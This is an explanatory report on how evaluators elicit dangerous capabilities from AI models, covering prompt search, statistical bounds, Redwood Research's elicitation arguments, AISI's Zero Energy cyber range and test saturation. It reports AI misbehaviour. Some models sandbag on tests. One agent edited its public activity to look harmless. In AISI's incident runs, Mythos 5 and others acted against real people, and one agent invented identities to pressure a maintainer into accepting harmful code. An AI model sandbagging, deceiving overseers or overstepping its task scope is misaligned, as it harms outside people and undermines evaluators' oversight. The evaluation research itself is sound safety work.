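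The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers. According to the network, the chapter's third appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, reproducibility and external validity, which means that results carry over from the test to real conditions. A score inflated by selection bias would fall short on internal validity, and a prompt full of lessons about individual test tasks would fall short on external validity. A developer could meet all three requirements with either a hand-written prompt or a searched one.

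### What evaluators and developers report

Evaluators commonly remove safeguards when they test for hacking ability. OpenAI says some cyber evaluations by outside testers use lowered safeguards to measure a model's underlying capability. AISI, as a trusted tester, can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. This removes one source of false reassurance, but evaluators must still check whether the model itself refuses, because trained refusals are separate from the filters.

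In the reports that Wei and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI used 12 attempts and Anthropic used 30, and none of the evaluators refined prompts automatically. The review ended in early 2025, so some evaluators may have started doing so since.

OpenAI comes closest to requiring a margin. Its rule is to assume a high level of ability when it can't overcome a model's sandbagging, but the rule doesn't specify how many points to add to a score when the evaluators may simply have written a mediocre prompt.

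A fixed margin would be hard to justify. Better prompts added less than a point in some published comparisons and more than ten in others, and the gain depended heavily on the model, the task and the starting prompt. Evaluators could measure the gain on one test and use it as a rough guide to similar ones. AISI has a related idea, which is to use elicitation experiments to forecast, with few resources, what models will soon be able to do. If a model needs elaborate help to complete a task today, its successor may manage with an ordinary prompt.

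### Crossing a threshold and ruling out danger

A search for better prompts produces a lower bound on a model's ability, however thorough it is, because a still better prompt may exist. Evaluators and developers nevertheless often describe their aim as finding the upper limit of that ability, and AISI and the International Network both use similar language.

A lower bound is enough to show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can break into a hardened company network without human help, one verified break-in means those safeguards are required. A better prompt might show that the model can do it faster or more often, but that wouldn't change the decision.

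Showing that the model is below the threshold is much harder. If it fails all 20 attempts with the best prompt the evaluators found, its success rate with that prompt could still be 14%, since a model with that rate fails 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. More attempts would narrow the range of plausible rates for that prompt, but they wouldn't test prompts the evaluators didn't try. The developer therefore also needs an argument that nobody relevant will find a much better prompt.

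OpenAI faced this problem with Astra in August 2026. *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (Li, 2026) reports that the company concluded it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI did this before it had proof that Astra met the Critical threshold. In September it found that Astra did, which required only a lower bound on the model's capabilities.

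A later outside test gave a consistent result. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network, in every completed run. Unlike earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for the model to find, Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

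A model with a true success rate of 78% would win 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range, in this setup, is probably above 78%. AISI did not need a prompt search to conclude that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. They show that it was far less capable than its successors in AISI's setup, but a different prompt or scaffold might still have let it succeed. A developer who wanted to call it incapable would have to argue separately that none could have.

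### Bounding what users and deployment inputs can bring out

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examines what such an argument would require. The paper defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model could behave in a particular deployment. For a coding assistant, the measure of harm might be the number of hidden flaws it inserts into a company's software each month. The evaluator builds a similar but safer task, elicits the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real setting.

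Redwood distinguishes two aims. *Human-bounding elicitation* tries to find an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, modifying or equipping a model. *Generalization-bounding elicitation* tries to find an upper limit on what the model might do when something in its ordinary inputs triggers dangerous behaviour, even if nobody is trying to misuse it.

For human users, the evaluator compares the testers with the people they stand in for. Redwood gives the example of a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists likely to use the model. If the team fails, lone terrorists will probably fail too. The argument requires only that the team do at least as well as those attackers would, even if it misses the best possible prompt.

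Prompt search could strengthen the testers' side of that comparison. AISI says that malicious users differ in their skill with elicitation techniques, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A search replaces some skill with computing power, so testers who leave it out may underestimate an attacker with money and little experience. A search is less likely to make up for missing subject knowledge. Testers who know little biology may not recognize a promising plan, and their scoring program won't identify it either.

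The comparison also goes out of date as methods improve. Redwood's argument assumes a deployment in which neither the model nor the methods available to its users change, so Redwood suggests that developers repeat the evaluation from time to time. This works as long as they keep control of the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the testers would have to match everyone who might ever work on the model, which no team can plausibly do.

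Prompt search is much less useful for bounding what deployment inputs might unlock. A model that deliberately fails tests might work normally once its input shows signs of real use, such as a long history of genuine emails. That input might be unlike any instruction an evaluator would write. If the model fails under every artificial prompt, an evolutionary search has no better-scoring prompts to build on, as with a well-made password lock.

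Developers can test a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request. Redwood thinks this training removes habits that show up in many situations, such as a general reluctance to do harm, but it may not remove sandbagging confined to a few important tests. Developers must then either argue that such sandbagging is unlikely or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task.

One of Redwood's arguments against sandbagging was that the models of the time could barely reason about deceiving their testers. That argument is now much weaker. Researchers have since observed sandbagging in experiments, and an agent in a July 2026 AISI test edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless.

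Separating tuning data from test data doesn't solve the problem either. Redwood imagines ten dangerous tasks, randomly split into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags only on collusion with other AIs, and that task is in the test set, the training tasks would not correct it. A prompt search has the same weakness, because it improves prompts only for failures that occur in its tuning tasks.

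### Whether search should be routine

No official guidance argues for making evolutionary search a standard part of testing, though several sources give reasons that would support it. AISI complains of inconsistent methods, and with a search, evaluators could give every model the same starting prompts and the same budget. The search program would also keep the record of changes that the International Network wants, and the results would depend less on which evaluators ran the test.

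These advantages are real but limited. In the studies by Guo and colleagues and by Lumer and colleagues, the outcome still varied with the starting prompts and between runs. Someone also has to choose the scoring method and the model that writes the variants. Evaluators can fix these choices and the starting prompts in advance, which makes the procedure consistent even if the resulting prompts are not equally good.

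The strongest reason to search for prompts is that attackers can do something similar. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, this cost less than $36 in computing. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to match the resources of relevant adversaries seems to imply that evaluators should spend at least that much. But simply repeating attempts produced most of the same gain in those experiments, so evaluators could follow the advice without evolving any prompts.

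One argument against prompt search is that better methods exist. *The Elicitation Game* and Taylor and colleagues both recommend fine-tuning where possible. Without good demonstrations, evaluators should train the model not to refuse. If they can't train it at all, they should combine prompting techniques such as worked examples and prefill. Barnett and Thiergart's example of GPT-4 Turbo in a new scaffold suggests that better tools can also matter more than wording.

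Fine-tuning also has a weakness. Redwood warns that a model may do worse imitating people than using strategies suited to its own strengths. On one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. A search that keeps whichever prompts work needs no human demonstration and might preserve such a habit. Reinforcement learning might also preserve it, and can change far more than the prompt.

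The International Network warns that elicitation can overfit, which makes a model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can handle this with fresh tasks if they have enough. Cost is the larger obstacle for agents. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A search with 400 such runs would cost about $67,000 and take 6,160 machine-hours. At GPT-6 Astra's medians of 42.6 hours and $429, it would cost about $172,000 and take almost two machine-years.

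Search therefore seems most useful to an outside evaluator who can't fine-tune the model, has many short tasks with reliable automatic scoring, and has already tried sensible prompts and allowed several attempts. A developer with access to the weights will usually have better uses for the same budget, especially if the worry is sandbagging.

### When extra runs can cause harm

A search also needs many more runs than a single evaluation, and some runs are dangerous in themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute gave the agents the internet access that a capable attacker would have and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

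AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The most serious was an attempt to get harmful code accepted into a piece of open-source software. The agent invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

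Two of the 19 actions came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine affected runs were among Mythos 5's 43. At that rate, a search with 400 rollouts would have produced more than 80 runs with unsanctioned actions. This estimate is crude because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, which is also a reason to worry about running hundreds of agents on the same problem.

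The wording of the prompt contributed to the incident. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat going beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because this hadn't seemed necessary before. But AISI doesn't blame the prompt alone, since some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

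An automatic search could create similar faults and then select for them. If a model solves fewer tasks when its prompt forbids contact with outsiders, a search that counts only solved tasks will select a prompt without that rule. Reading the winning prompt at the end would be too late, because the search would already have run it and every discarded variant.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its evaluations. It then resumed most of its testing. These changes make large numbers of runs safer but more expensive. Tighter internet controls may also make a test less like a real attack, although AISI hopes to preserve realism.

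### Tests on which a better prompt has nothing to reveal

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. If a model solves 97 of 100 tasks with a hand-written prompt, a better prompt can add at most three, and some of those may be impossible because of errors in the test. If a prompt search brings no improvement on such a test, that doesn't show that the hand-written prompt would be good enough on harder tasks.

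Hacking tests have been saturating quickly. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reports that agents built by the security firm Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, according to its co-founder David Slater. By late 2025, Slater's team had dismissed those benchmarks as "totally saturated". The article also quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months".

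Software tests have the same problem. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated set of tasks. With this much uncertainty, it would be very hard to tell whether a prompt had doubled the model's time horizon.

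In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. With harder tasks, prompts could affect scores again, but every rollout would take longer, making a full search even less practical.

A new test may not stay useful for long. AISI and SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them. A better prompt could still make the Astra models' attacks faster and cheaper, which matters to an attacker with a limited budget, but it couldn't raise a success rate that was already 100%. A prompt search would have had plenty of room to improve GPT-5.6 Sol's result, but no successful run to build on.
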